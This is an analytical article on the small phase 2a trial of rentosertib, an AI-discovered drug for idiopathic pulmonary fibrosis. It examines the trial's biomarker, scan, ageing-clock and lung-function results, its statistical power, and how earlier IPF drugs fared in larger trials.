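MedPath's *AI discovered drug rentosertib shows promising phase IIa results* reports the changes in MMP10 and FAP in the high-dose group. A fall in FAP could mean that fewer fibroblasts were active. But Pedersen, Thorlacius-Ussing and colleagues (2024), in *Fibroblast Activation Protein (FAP)-Mediated Cleavage of Type III Collagen*, studied FAP activity as a possible blood marker for lung cancer and a form of arthritis, so it isn't specific to scarred lungs. Type I collagen is also the main protein in bone, and a blood test can't show which organ a fragment came from.

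Insilico also found that patients whose COL1A1 fell more tended to gain more FVC, as did those whose IL-10 rose more. Neither Springer Nature Communities nor Kasianov gives the strength of these correlations.

### What a change in a protein can show

Drug developers use measurements like these to check that a drug does something relevant in the body. If rentosertib had left every scarring protein unchanged, the FVC result would be harder to believe. A drug that weakens the TGF-β signal should lower COL1A1, because that signal causes fibroblasts to make collagen.

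COL1A1 fell in all three drug arms, but patients on 30 mg once daily lost slightly more FVC than those on placebo, so a fall in COL1A1 doesn't necessarily mean that patients benefit. Either the fall was too small to matter at that dose, or COL1A1 in the blood is a poor predictor of the change in FVC over 12 weeks.

Blood markers can be a poor guide to a drug's benefit, even for nintedanib, which slows the loss of FVC. *Circulating biomarkers in subjects with progressive pulmonary fibrosis* reports results from INBUILD, a large trial of nintedanib in related scarring diseases. Pro-C3, a marker of new collagen, was slightly higher on nintedanib than on placebo at weeks 12 and 24, but not at week 52. Two markers of inflammation were also higher at week 12 but not at week 52. Anyone judging nintedanib by these markers at week 12 might have concluded that it made scarring and inflammation worse.

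Other markers in INBUILD moved in the hoped-for direction, so blood tests have some use. But with several markers to choose from, researchers can easily find some that support a drug and say less about the others.

### Many proteins and few patients

Even if none of the 2,841 proteins had any real connection with FVC, about 142 would appear to be linked to it if researchers tested each one at the usual 5% threshold. With 42 patients, the strongest of these false correlations would typically be around 0.5 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), which would look impressive if shown alone.

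A stricter threshold would remove most of them. COL1A1 is an obvious protein to check in a disease of excess collagen, so a result for it is more trustworthy than one for a protein picked from the full list because it fitted well.

*AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* (Öz, 2026) reports that the 2026 study found changes in 326 proteins on rentosertib and only two on placebo. Part of this difference could come from the size of the groups. If the 42 patients were split between the arms in the same proportions as the whole trial, about 32 were on rentosertib and 10 on placebo. A protein whose average change equals one standard deviation would have a p-value of about 0.000003 in 32 patients but about 0.01 in 10, which would fail a strict threshold.

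This matters if the researchers combined the three drug arms to get the figure of 326. It would be fairer to test whether each protein changed differently on the drug than on placebo. Even so, 326 is a large number, and rentosertib probably did alter the blood proteins. That is easy for a drug to do, since one that irritates the liver would also change many of them.

### Why the link with FVC is weak evidence

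A correlation between COL1A1 and FVC doesn't show that the drug caused either change. A patient who is getting over a chest infection may have less inflammation, less tissue repair and a better breathing test, regardless of treatment. Combining the arms can also create a correlation. If rentosertib lowers COL1A1 but has no effect on FVC, and the 60 mg once-daily arm has a good FVC result by chance, the two measures will still be correlated across all the patients.

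Studies of other drugs have found similar correlations. In *Surfactant protein A as a biomarker of outcomes of anti-fibrotic drug therapy*, patients with IPF took one of the older antifibrotics for six months. Surfactant protein A, which leaks into the blood from damaged air sacs, tended to rise in those whose FVC fell, with a correlation of −0.46. This makes it a reasonable marker of the course of the disease, but such a marker would follow FVC even if the treatment did nothing.

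It would help to know whether COL1A1 and FVC were also correlated in the placebo arm. If they were, COL1A1 follows the disease in general, and the correlation is weak evidence about rentosertib's effect. Insilico suggests that COL1A1 might predict which patients will respond best, but it compared changes in both measures over the same 12 weeks. COL1A1 would predict a response only if it changed by week 2 or 4 and FVC rose afterward.

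### The lung scans

Qureight (2025), a company in Cambridge, England, used deep-learning software to measure how severe the patients' disease was from CT scans, which are detailed X-ray images of the lungs. It found no statistically significant differences between the arms at the start of the trial. It then compared the patients with others in its database and called them "fully representative of global IPF populations". Insilico says they resemble the patients in PROFILE, a British study that followed people with IPF.

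The first finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because Qureight's announcement gives no figures for the size of any differences. If scarring covered 20% of the lungs on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two arms of 17 or 18 patients could differ by almost 7 points without the difference being statistically significant.

"Fully representative" is also too strong for a trial that excluded people with recent acute exacerbations, abnormal electrocardiograms or very poor gas transfer. The patients may well resemble those in other IPF trials, which have similar rules. Qureight also says its results suggest the trial's benefits "will be replicated" in larger populations. Having typical patients helps a real effect carry over to other people, but it doesn't make the effect more likely to be real.

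Qureight calls the work a collaboration with Insilico and doesn't say who paid for it. The company sells this kind of analysis to drug developers, and its chief executive said it hoped to work on later stages of rentosertib's development.

According to the announcement, Qureight would present the analysis at the European Respiratory Society's congress in Amsterdam on 5–9 September 2025. The congress ran from 27 September to 1 October, according to AJMC. The passage on rentosertib in *ERS Congress 2025* covers blood proteins and FVC but gives no scan results.

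Scans from before and after treatment would have been much more useful, because they show the scarring itself and depend less on a patient's effort than a breathing test does. Qureight compared such scans in a 12-week trial of another drug, ENV-101, using 16 patients on the drug and 18 on placebo (AJMC, 2025). For rentosertib, Qureight announced only the baseline analysis.

### The ageing-clock study

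To build an ageing clock, which estimates a person's age from a biological sample, developers take samples from thousands of people whose ages they know and look for patterns that change with age. In its simplest form, a clock based on proteins is a weighted sum:

predicted age = a + b₁ × protein 1 + b₂ × protein 2 + …

If a 67-year-old has proteins typical of a 70-year-old, the clock predicts an age of 70. Some clocks are instead trained to predict the risk of death, which they may also express in years.

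In September 2026, *Nature Biotechnology* published a study in which researchers from Insilico, Harvard Medical School and elsewhere applied six such clocks to samples from the 42 patients, whose average age was 67. At week 4, the four clocks trained on age gave readings 2.71 to 3.46 years lower in the 60 mg once-daily arm, according to The Rundown's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* (2026). Readings from the two clocks trained on mortality didn't change significantly in that arm, according to TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger*.

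The most consistent results came from patients taking 30 mg twice daily. The Next Web reports the fall of 2.7 to 3.5 years for that group, but Öz, The Rundown and TechSpot all report it for 60 mg once daily, which is more likely to be right. Readings in the placebo group changed little or rose slightly. None of these sources gives a separate figure for 30 mg once daily.

*AI-designed lung disease drug lowers biological age markers in early trial* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a fall of up to six years in biological age on one clock. The readings stopped falling after week 4, and the statistical evidence was weaker by week 12. The authors don't know why. They suggest that the body may have adapted to the drug, that another dosing schedule may work better, or that the clocks may have reached the limit of what they could detect. Chance may also have made week 4 look the best of the three time points.

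Of 54 comparisons, 21 met the study's threshold for significance. If the threshold was 5% and the drug had no effect, one would expect about three. But the comparisons aren't independent, because a chance change in one group's proteins can affect several clocks at several visits.

#### Are six clocks six pieces of evidence?

The six clocks are less independent than Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, suggested to The Next Web. He said their agreement was convincing because they came from six independent groups and shared "neither their features nor their training data". But O'Sullivan's list of the six includes two versions of one clock, OrganAge, and The Rundown reports that LTBP2, a protein associated with fibrosis, influences all six. *ERS Congress 2025* lists LTBP2 among the proteins whose levels fell in patients taking rentosertib.

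If each clock added two years for every doubling of LTBP2, a drug that halved LTBP2 would take two years off all six readings, even if no other protein changed. The real weights are probably smaller and differ between clocks, but other proteins linked to scarring could have the same effect.

Insilico developed one of the clocks, and Zhavoronkov is the study's lead author. But the researchers have released the protein data and their software, so other scientists can check how much the result depends on LTBP2 and similar proteins.

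#### Slower ageing or less lung disease?

Slower ageing can't explain a fall of this size. Over four weeks, a drug that stopped ageing completely would lower the reading by only about four weeks (0.08 years) compared with placebo. A fall of three years would mean either that the drug reversed ageing very quickly or that the clocks were measuring something other than ageing.

Disease is a plausible reason for changes in protein-based age estimates. An earlier protein clock showed signs of faster ageing in people with severe COVID-19, according to a summary from the journal Aging. A severe infection can change many blood proteins within days, and recovery can reverse those changes. IPF also involves inflammation and tissue damage, so a drug that reduced either could make a patient's blood look younger without affecting ageing elsewhere in the body. Rentosertib might also lower proteins such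 as LTBP2 directly, without improving the lungs.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, though they tried by comparing the patients' proteins with those of 55,319 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. In patients taking 30 mg twice daily, proteins that normally change with age moved in the opposite direction, while in patients on placebo they moved in the usual direction. But 12 weeks of normal ageing would be very hard to detect in about ten people. If the change on placebo was real, worsening IPF is a more likely cause.

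The results by arm fit the disease explanation less well. The clock readings fell most consistently at 30 mg twice daily, but FVC rose most at 60 mg once daily. If the clocks measured only lung disease, both results would be expected in the same arm. The clocks could be measuring something besides the lungs, but with only about ten or eleven patients per arm, either ranking could be due to chance.

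A three-year fall in predicted age doesn't mean people will live three years longer, though Zhavoronkov has spoken of what it would mean to "add 3 years to everyone's life". In a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing* (2026), Vadim Gladyshev, a Harvard professor who helped build one of the clocks, said the study clearly showed a fall in predicted age. But Gladyshev warned that the sample was small, that clocks aren't always reliable and that the result might apply only to people with IPF.

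Researchers could test the disease explanation by applying the same clocks to stored blood from trials of nintedanib. If nintedanib also lowered the readings, the drop would probably be due to treatment of the lungs. To show that rentosertib affects ageing itself, researchers would have to study people who don't have IPF.

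## How much can 71 patients and 12 weeks establish?

After 12 weeks, the average change in FVC was 118.7 mL better on 60 mg of rentosertib once daily than on placebo. If that is the drug's true effect, it works better than anything patients can take now. But a trial of this size could produce such a gap with a much weaker drug, and occasionally with one that does nothing. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is weak evidence of how well the drug works.

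### How precise is the comparison with placebo?

The precision of a difference between two averages depends on how much patients vary and how many there are:

SE = SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

SE is the standard error of the difference, SD is the standard deviation of individual patients' changes in FVC, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two arms.

An SD of 200 mL is a reasonable assumption. It is a little above the 114 to 183 mL in the four arms of GENESIS-IPF, but arms that small give poor estimates of spread, so a larger trial is a useful check. ELEVATE-IPF tested deupirfenidone, a modified form of pirfenidone, and also had pirfenidone and placebo arms. HCPLive (2026) reports a 26-week difference between pirfenidone and placebo of 60.9 mL, with a 95% confidence interval from −18.3 to 140.0 mL. ConsultantLive reports 257 patients in four equal arms, or about 64 in each. These figures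 imply an SE of about 40 mL and an SD of about 230 mL. Patients' changes should vary less over 12 weeks than over 26, so 200 mL is plausible.

With 18 patients on 60 mg once daily and 17 on placebo:

SE = 200 × √(1/18 + 1/17) ≈ 68 mL

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −14 to +251 mL. That range runs from an effect slightly worse than placebo to a 12-week gain larger than what most patients lose in a year.

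That calculation assumes that everyone had a reading at week 12, which is almost certainly wrong. Springer Nature Communities gives confidence intervals for the two averages: +10.9 to +185.9 mL on 60 mg once daily and −116.1 to +75.6 mL on placebo. Given the standard deviations in Insilico's listing application, those intervals are consistent, to within rounding, with readings from ten patients on the drug and 14 on placebo. That is fewer than the 12 and 15 who finished treatment, perhaps because some missed the last breathing test or couldn't do it properly. With those numbers and the trial's own standard deviations, the difference between the averages has an SE of 66 mL and an interval of −11 to +248 mL. The result hardly changes because the smaller spread offsets the missing readings.

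Insilico's own test, which adjusts for starting FVC and fills in missing values, gives a smaller difference of 97.4 mL, with a p-value of 0.16. *Novel, AI-Procured ISM001-055 Demonstrates Great Promise for Treatment of IPF* (Munz, 2024) had reported "significant gains" over placebo at the top dose. If "significant" there means statistically significant, the later test contradicts that claim.

One patient may explain the contradiction. The average loss on placebo was 62.3 mL when GEN reported the first results and 20.3 mL later, probably because the later figure includes a patient with an unreliable starting measurement. If so, p-values for the unadjusted difference can be reconstructed from the published averages and spreads:

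| Treatment of the one placebo patient | Difference from placebo | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Included as measured | 118.7 mL | 0.09 |
| Included, with the two early readings averaged | 140 mL | 0.02 |
| Left out | 160.7 mL | 0.008 |

The middle row assumes that the day 1 reading was 600 mL too low. This helps Insilico's case somewhat, because a bad reading in the placebo arm may be hiding part of a real effect. But the p-value doesn't deserve much trust if one faulty spirometer reading can move the result from unconvincing to fairly strong.

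### How many patients would it take?

Power is the chance that a trial finds a statistically significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of patients this requires in each arm, n, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ d)²

Here d is the true difference between the drug and placebo. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. By chance, the measured difference will be above or below the true one, but in 80% of trials it will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below. So for 80% of trials to reach significance, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. For two arms of n patients each, the standard error is SD × √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 times that and solving for n gives the formula.

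Detecting a true difference of 100 mL with an SD of 200 mL would require 2 × 7.84 × 4, or 63, patients per arm. If a third of patients had no final reading, the trial would have to enrol about 95 per arm.

| True difference from placebo | Patients needed per arm | Chance that arms of 18 and 17 detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 mL | 392 | 9% |
| 60 mL | 175 | 14% |
| 100 mL | 63 | 32% |
| 150 mL | 28 | 60% |
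| 190 mL | 18 | 80% |

GENESIS-IPF could reliably detect only a difference in forced vital capacity (FVC) of about 190 mL or more. Placebo patients in FIBRONEER-IPF, the large nerandomilast trial, lost less than that in a year. A drug that stopped all decline for 12 weeks would produce a difference from placebo of about 40 mL, which GENESIS-IPF would have missed nine times out of ten.

Other developers have planned larger trials for this reason. *Phase 2 study design and analysis approach for BBT-877* attributes early IPF results that don't hold up in phase 3 to small, short trials, and describes a two-arm trial with 120 patients and 24 weeks of treatment. With 60 patients per arm, it could detect a difference of about 100 mL if the SD were still 200 mL at 24 weeks. CTIS's *A Study to Investigate MBS2320 Patients with IPF* describes a trial with a planned 306 patients. Its main aim was to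 measure the change in FVC over 12 weeks, which GENESIS-IPF also measured.

PINTA, a trial of the drug GLPG1205, was closer in size to GENESIS-IPF, with 68 patients followed for 26 weeks. Clinical Trials Arena reported a smaller decline in FVC on the drug and called the result promising, but noted that the trial wasn't designed to reach statistical significance. In *GLPG1205 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Strambu, Seemayer and Fagard report no significant difference from placebo. Both descriptions are accurate, and results from trials of this size can often be described either way.

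Low power also means that a non-significant result is weak evidence against a drug. Even pirfenidone did not reach significance in ELEVATE-IPF (p = 0.13, close to rentosertib's 0.16). Much larger trials have shown that pirfenidone slows the loss of FVC, but GENESIS-IPF is the only published comparison of rentosertib with placebo in patients.

### Why small trials exaggerate

Suppose that rentosertib's true advantage over placebo is 50 mL, and that many teams run the same trial with 18 patients in one arm and 17 in the other. Their results would centre on 50 mL but vary widely, with a standard error of 68 mL. A result would have to exceed 133 mL (1.96 × 68) to be statistically significant, and only about one trial in nine would reach that threshold. The average advantage in those trials would be about 165 mL, more than three times the true value. Even if every team did everything correctly,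 looking only at the significant results would exaggerate the drug's effect.

AJMC (2024) makes the same point about phase 2 trials in IPF, several of which gave better results than the larger trials that followed. Rentosertib's result isn't statistically significant in Insilico's own test, so it wasn't selected for significance. It was still selected in a looser sense, because a company is more likely to pursue and publicise a drug after an encouraging trial.

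Choosing the best of three doses also exaggerates the effect. With an SD of 200 mL and 18 patients, an arm's average has a standard error of 47 mL. If all three doses work equally well, the highest of the three arms' averages will typically be about 40 mL (0.85 standard errors) above the true value. So if every dose of rentosertib truly beat placebo by 40 mL, the best arm would beat it by about 80 mL on average.

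What if no dose worked at all? The observed gap of 118.7 mL is 1.75 standard errors above zero. A single useless dose would do that well or better about 4% of the time. With three chances, the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)³ ≈ 11%

This calculation treats the three comparisons as independent. They share a placebo arm, so a chance result in that arm shifts all three in the same direction, and the true figure is nearer 10%. Using Insilico's adjusted difference and its standard error raises it to about 18%. The probability that rentosertib doesn't work is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial was run.

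One way to combine the two is to start from a prior estimate and move it towards the trial's result:

new estimate = prior + w × (result − prior)

The weight w is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the trial's. Suppose that a specialist expected a new IPF drug to beat placebo by about 20 mL over 12 weeks, roughly halving the decline, with a standard deviation of 40 mL for the uncertainty. Insilico's adjusted result is 97.4 mL with a standard error of 69.7 mL, so:

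w = 40² ÷ (40² + 69.7²) ≈ 0.25

new estimate = 20 + 0.25 × (97.4 − 20) ≈ 39 mL

The specialist's probability that the drug has some benefit would rise from 69% to 87%. The prior is invented, and a more sceptical prior or an allowance for picking the best arm would give lower numbers. Still, the size of the update seems about right. The trial should make people noticeably more hopeful about rentosertib, but their best guess for its effect should stay well below the published figure.

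### Can a drug add 98 mL in 12 weeks?

Placebo patients in FIBRONEER-IPF lost FVC at a rate equivalent to about 42 mL over 12 weeks. In the earlier 12-week trial of nerandomilast, patients on placebo plus an older antifibrotic lost 59.2 mL, according to Pulmonary Fibrosis News. A drug that completely halted IPF would therefore leave FVC unchanged and beat placebo by about 40 to 60 mL. Patients on 60 mg of rentosertib once daily gained an average of 98.4 mL, which stopping the decline can't explain.

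If the gain is real, rentosertib might be reversing some of the scarring, which would be new for an IPF treatment. The three approved drugs only slow the disease. The gain could also come from a short-term effect that doesn't change the scars. Less inflammation or swelling could make the lungs easier to fill within weeks, and a patient who coughs less can finish a long breath out. Patients would welcome either improvement, but it might not slow the scarring.

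Noise remains a serious possible explanation for the gain, partly because the published interval, +10.9 to +185.9 mL, is too narrow. It appears to use the multiplier 1.96, which suits large samples. With only ten patients, the standard deviation is uncertain and the right multiplier is 2.26. This widens the interval to about −3 to +199 mL, which just includes an average change of zero. A drug that only halted the decline could therefore have produced this result by chance.

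Gains in individual patients are even weaker evidence that a drug works. If untreated patients lose 40 mL of FVC on average, with an SD of 200 mL, about 42% of them will record a gain at week 12. McCrear (2026), in *Inhaled LTI-03 for IPF*, reports that 8 of 24 patients had gained FVC after 12 weeks in a trial that was still blinded, so some of the eight may have been on placebo. In a 12-week trial of another drug, GRI-0621, 39% of patients on the drug gained FVC and 80% of those on placebo lost it, so up to one in five placebo patients held steady or improved (AJMC, 2026).

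### What could change after week 12

Most IPF drugs work by slowing a decline, so their benefit accumulates. Placebo patients in FIBRONEER-IPF lost 183.5 mL in a year. A drug that halved this loss would be ahead of placebo by about 21 mL at week 12 and 92 mL at week 52. Variation between patients also grows over the year, but proportionally less than the drug's advantage. With an SD of 200 mL at week 12 and an assumed 300 mL at week 52, a trial would need about 1,400 patients per arm to detect the drug's effect at week 12 and about 170 at week 52. A short trial is therefore reasonable for detecting a large, fast effect but very poor for detecting the kind of benefit that existing drugs provide.

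A large early effect might not last, either. If rentosertib gave a one-off gain of 98.4 mL and patients then declined at the usual rate, they would be back to their starting FVC about 28 weeks later. They would still be ahead of untreated patients, but the gap would stop growing. If the drug also slowed the scarring, the gap would widen every month. Both possibilities would look the same at week 12.

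Rentosertib's mechanism is another reason to want longer trials. The drug weakens the last stage of Wnt signalling, one of the pathways that drive scarring. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a recent review, notes that the lining of the air sacs also needs Wnt signals to repair itself, so drugs that block the pathway require long-term safety checks. A drug could plausibly reduce scarring at first and impair repair later. There's no evidence that rentosertib does this, but a 12-week trial would be unlikely to detect it.

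### Would the result hold in other patients?

According to Buntz, the investigators name three main limitations: the small arms, the short follow-up, and the "geographical and demographic homogeneity" of the patients, who all lived in China and were of similar race. This homogeneity leaves open whether people elsewhere would respond the same way, though it doesn't make the comparison with placebo less fair.

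Drug exposure may differ between countries, because people's genes affect how fast they clear many drugs and a fixed 60 mg dose is larger relative to body weight in a lighter person. Blood levels in the phase 1 trials were similar in New Zealand and China, which is reassuring, but those volunteers were healthy. Diagnosis and other treatment also vary between countries. No country had approved nerandomilast at the time of GENESIS-IPF, so the trial provides no evidence on combining it with rentosertib.

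Insilico and its investigators weigh this limitation differently. In the company's post on Springer Nature Communities, the trial team is "optimistic" about applying the results worldwide. AJMC quotes the investigators' conclusion that longer trials should test the drug in a "larger, heterogeneous sample" that is global. The investigators' position is easier to defend because, even if the patients are typical of people with IPF, about ten readings in the key arm are too few to show reliably what the drug does.

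#### Patients already taking an antifibrotic

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist at TherapeutAix who was not involved in the trial, was more worried about combinations with existing drugs. Cruwys told Drug Discovery News that before starting a larger trial, "I'd want to explain why they're not seeing additivity", meaning an added benefit in patients who already take nintedanib or pirfenidone. Cruwys argued that a drug without this added benefit would struggle commercially, because both older drugs will soon get cheaper as their patents expire.

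The commercial point is strong, but the subgroup is too small to show that rentosertib adds no benefit to antifibrotics. About half the patients were taking an antifibrotic, according to the team's post, which would leave roughly five readings from such patients on 60 mg once daily. In the post, the team describes a "similar trend" with and without antifibrotics, while Drug Discovery News reports no additional benefit in combination.

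A proper test would compare the drug's effect in patients taking antifibrotics with its effect in patients not taking them. Each effect would be estimated from only half the trial, and the difference between them would include the error in both estimates, so the test needs about four times as many patients as measuring the overall effect with the same precision. Detecting a 100 mL difference between the two effects would require around 250 patients per arm.

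### What a trial of this size can do

Phase 2a trials of IPF drugs often have designs like that of the rentosertib trial. For example, a trial of bexotegrast had four doses, at least 12 weeks of treatment, adverse events as the primary endpoint and FVC as an exploratory measure (Lancaster, 2024).

GENESIS-IPF showed that most patients could take rentosertib for 12 weeks, but it was too small and short to rule out rare or delayed harms. It could measure blood levels of the drug much more precisely than an effect on the lungs. If the standard deviation of drug exposure across patients is 40% of the mean, the average of 18 patients has a standard error of about 9%.

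Choosing a dose is harder. If 60 mg once daily were truly better than 30 mg twice daily by 40 mL of FVC, it would show the better FVC result only about 73% of the time, given 18 patients in each arm and an SD of 200 mL. Much larger trials can have the same difficulty. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a 52-week phase 3 trial of admilparant, another IPF drug, with about 1,255 patients in three equal groups. The 60 mg dose significantly improved FVC compared with placebo, but the 120 mg dose didn't. Judging by FVC alone, 60 mg of rentosertib once daily is a sensible dose to test further, but the trial gives only modest evidence that it is the best one, and a third of the patients on it stopped early.

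The trial's investigators are fairly modest about its results. Xu Zuojun, who led it, said in a statement from Insilico Medicine that the number of patients in each group was "relatively limited" and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings. In the paper, the investigators call the results "encouraging for additional study". Tejaswini Kulkarni, a lung specialist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham whom Insilico quotes in its post, refers to "early signs of improved lung function". In the same post, Toby Maher of the University of Southern California goes further than one small trial of one drug can support, saying that the company's approach offers a roadmap to drugs with a "much higher chance" of approval.

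Cruwys was cautiously optimistic about TNIK as a target, because it takes part in several scarring pathways, but was unsure that rentosertib would succeed in a larger trial. Cruwys said that Insilico had used the same kinds of data, pathways and animal models as the rest of the industry, and that this approach had produced no new IPF drug in 14 years. Nerandomilast's approval ended that gap, but most of the other candidates in those years failed in later trials.

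## How have other drugs for the disease fared after promising small trials?

Several IPF drugs looked good in phase 2 and then failed in larger trials, and two of them may have harmed patients. A few others worked in larger trials, though usually with a smaller effect than in the first trial. In the table, each pair of FVC changes lists the drug first and placebo second, and "points" are points of percent predicted FVC.

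| Drug | Phase 2 trial | FVC change in phase 2 | Later trial | FVC result in the later trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | 23 patients, 12 weeks | +25 vs −70 mL | ISABELA 1 and 2: 1,306 patients, 52 weeks, stopped early | No benefit |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | 117 patients, 28 weeks | −2.5 vs −4.8 points | STARSCAPE: 664 patients, 52 weeks, stopped early | No benefit |
| Pamrevlumab | 103 patients, 48 weeks | −2.9 vs −7.2 points | ZEPHYRUS-1: 356 patients, 48 weeks | 70 mL better than placebo, not significant |
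| Bexotegrast, 320 mg | 119 patients, 12 weeks | +29 vs −111 mL | BEACON-IPF: about 350 planned, 52 weeks, stopped early | 46 mL better at first, 8 mL by week 24 |
| Nintedanib | 432 patients, 52 weeks | −60 vs −190 mL | INPULSIS-1 and 2: 1,066 patients, 52 weeks | 125 and 94 mL better |
| Nerandomilast, 18 mg | 147 patients, 12 weeks | +6 vs −82 mL alone; +3 vs −59 mL with an antifibrotic | FIBRONEER-IPF: 1,177 patients, 52 weeks | 69 mL better |
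| Admilparant, 60 mg | 278 patients, 26 weeks | −1.2 vs −2.7 points | ALOFT-IPF: about 1,255 patients, 52 weeks | Significantly better, size unpublished |
| Deupirfenidone | 257 patients, 26 weeks | −22 vs −113 mL | No result yet | |
| Taladegib | 41 patients, 12 weeks | +1.9 vs −1.3 points | No result yet | |

These drugs are only a selection, and they can be compared only loosely because they act on different targets, their phase 2 trials ranged from 23 to 432 patients, and background therapy varied. About 80% of the patients in bexotegrast's first trial were taking an antifibrotic, while patients in ziritaxestat's first trial weren't allowed to take nintedanib.

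### Benefits that disappeared

Ziritaxestat blocks autotaxin, an enzyme that makes lysophosphatidic acid (LPA), a fatty signalling molecule that promotes scarring. Its phase 2a trial lasted 12 weeks, as GENESIS-IPF did, and had 23 patients. FVC rose by 25 mL on the drug and fell by 70 mL on placebo, according to the review *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*. AJMC's *Overcoming Failures* describes the improvement as statistically significant, which is doubtful. If patients' changes in FVC had a standard deviation of 200 mL, the 95 mL difference would have a standard error of at least 83 mL, however the patients were split between the arms.

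*Ziritaxestat, a Novel Autotaxin Inhibitor, and Lung Function in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Maher, Ford and colleagues, 2023) reports the two phase 3 trials. Each was meant to have 250 patients per arm, enough to detect a yearly benefit of 80 mL. Patients on the higher dose lost 22.7 mL less FVC per year than those on placebo in ISABELA 1, and 2.8 mL less in ISABELA 2. The upper limit of the confidence interval in ISABELA 2 was 52.4 mL, so the benefit after a year of treatment was almost certainly smaller than the small trial had seemed to show in 12 weeks.

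More patients also died on the drug. Across both trials, 8.9% of patients died on the higher dose, 7.0% on the lower dose and 5.5% on placebo. The hazard ratio for the higher dose was 1.8 (confidence interval 1.1 to 3.0). An independent committee monitoring the data recommended stopping both trials. A 12-week trial of 23 people had almost no chance of detecting this difference in deaths.

Maher and colleagues don't know why later trials didn't confirm the early result. They suggest that the phase 2a trial was too small and too short, and that too few of its patients took standard treatment. Ziritaxestat raises the level of nintedanib in the blood, which may have made nintedanib harder to tolerate. Among nintedanib users in ISABELA 2, 22.5% of those on the higher dose of ziritaxestat reduced their nintedanib because of diarrhoea, compared with 8.8% of those on placebo. But a quarter to a third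 of the patients took neither of the older drugs, so this interaction can't easily explain the lack of overall benefit.

Ziritaxestat did reach its target. LPA in the blood fell by up to about 90% in the small trial, and it also fell in most patients in phase 3. Insilico cites changes in blood proteins as support for rentosertib, but ziritaxestat failed despite changing its blood marker.

Zinpentraxin alfa is a manufactured version of a blood protein that limits scarring. In phase 2, patients on the drug lost about half as much FVC as those on placebo over 28 weeks. The later STARSCAPE trial found no benefit, with average losses of 215 and 236 mL in its two arms. Its investigators then reanalyzed the phase 2 data and found that extreme declines in two placebo patients had produced the apparent benefit.

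One placebo patient also strongly influences the rentosertib result, but that patient's gain was probably false and made the drug look worse. Rentosertib's advantage therefore isn't the same kind of error, though its p-value is just as sensitive to a single patient.

The failure of pamrevlumab, an antibody against a growth factor involved in scarring, is harder to attribute to a short trial, because its phase 2 trial, PRAISE, lasted 48 weeks. According to the review *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, 10.0% of patients on the drug died or lost at least 10 points of percent predicted FVC, compared with 31.4% on placebo, and lung scans also showed less scarring. But only 78 of the 103 patients completed the study.

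In ZEPHYRUS-1, patients lost 260 mL on pamrevlumab and 330 mL on placebo. The difference of 70 mL had a confidence interval from −60 to 190 mL, and the trial failed. Yet nerandomilast was approved after beating placebo by almost exactly the same amount in FIBRONEER-IPF. That trial had more than twice as many patients per arm, so it could measure the difference much more precisely. Pamrevlumab may therefore still help, but ZEPHYRUS-1 shows that any benefit is probably much smaller than PRAISE suggested.

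AJMC attributes the failure partly to antifibrotics that patients took during phase 3 but couldn't take in phase 2. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ZEPHYRUS-1 enrolled people who weren't taking an antifibrotic at the start. The explanation could apply only to those who began one later.

### A harm that took longer than 12 weeks to appear

Bexotegrast's first trial is the closest match to GENESIS-IPF. Both lasted 12 weeks and had about 20 people in each drug arm. Bexotegrast blocks two proteins that activate TGF-β, one of the main drivers of scarring.

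*Bexotegrast in Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Lancaster, Cottin and colleagues) reports that patients on 320 mg of bexotegrast gained 29.4 mL of forced vital capacity, while those on placebo lost 110.5 mL. The difference of 139.9 mL had a p-value of 0.012, lower than rentosertib's 0.16. Scans showed less progression of scarring at the two highest doses, and two blood markers of scarring fell. Only 5.7% of patients on bexotegrast stopped treatment early, compared with 26% of those on rentosertib.

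The FVC data had some weaknesses. Patients on 80 mg gained 25.6 mL and those on 160 mg lost 25.6 mL, so the benefit didn't rise steadily with dose. The investigators also left one placebo patient out of the main FVC analysis after seeing the data, because the patient's reading was an outlier on a statistical test and they judged it clinically implausible. The rentosertib trial has both problems too.

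The larger trial, BEACON-IPF, was meant to enrol 350 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review*. Pliant Therapeutics stopped giving the drug in February 2025 on the advice of an independent safety committee. By then, patients had taken it for an average of 17 weeks. Pulmonary Fibrosis News reported that about 10% of them had IPF-related adverse events, compared with under 3% on placebo.

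Pliant's fuller analysis of BEACON-IPF in June found a higher risk of disease progression at both doses of bexotegrast, counting acute exacerbations, hospital admissions for lung problems and deaths. The average time to progression was 33 weeks, and Pliant said that a 12-week trial might have missed the problem for that reason. Before this analysis, one could reasonably suspect that the placebo arm of BEACON-IPF had been lucky, because the rate of worsening IPF on bexotegrast was close to the 9.7% recorded as an adverse event among placebo patients in the phase 2a trial.

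The FVC benefit also faded. According to Fierce Biotech, patients on 160 mg were 72 mL ahead of placebo at first and 58 mL ahead by week 24. On 320 mg, the dose that had done best in phase 2a, the advantage fell from 46 mL to 8 mL.

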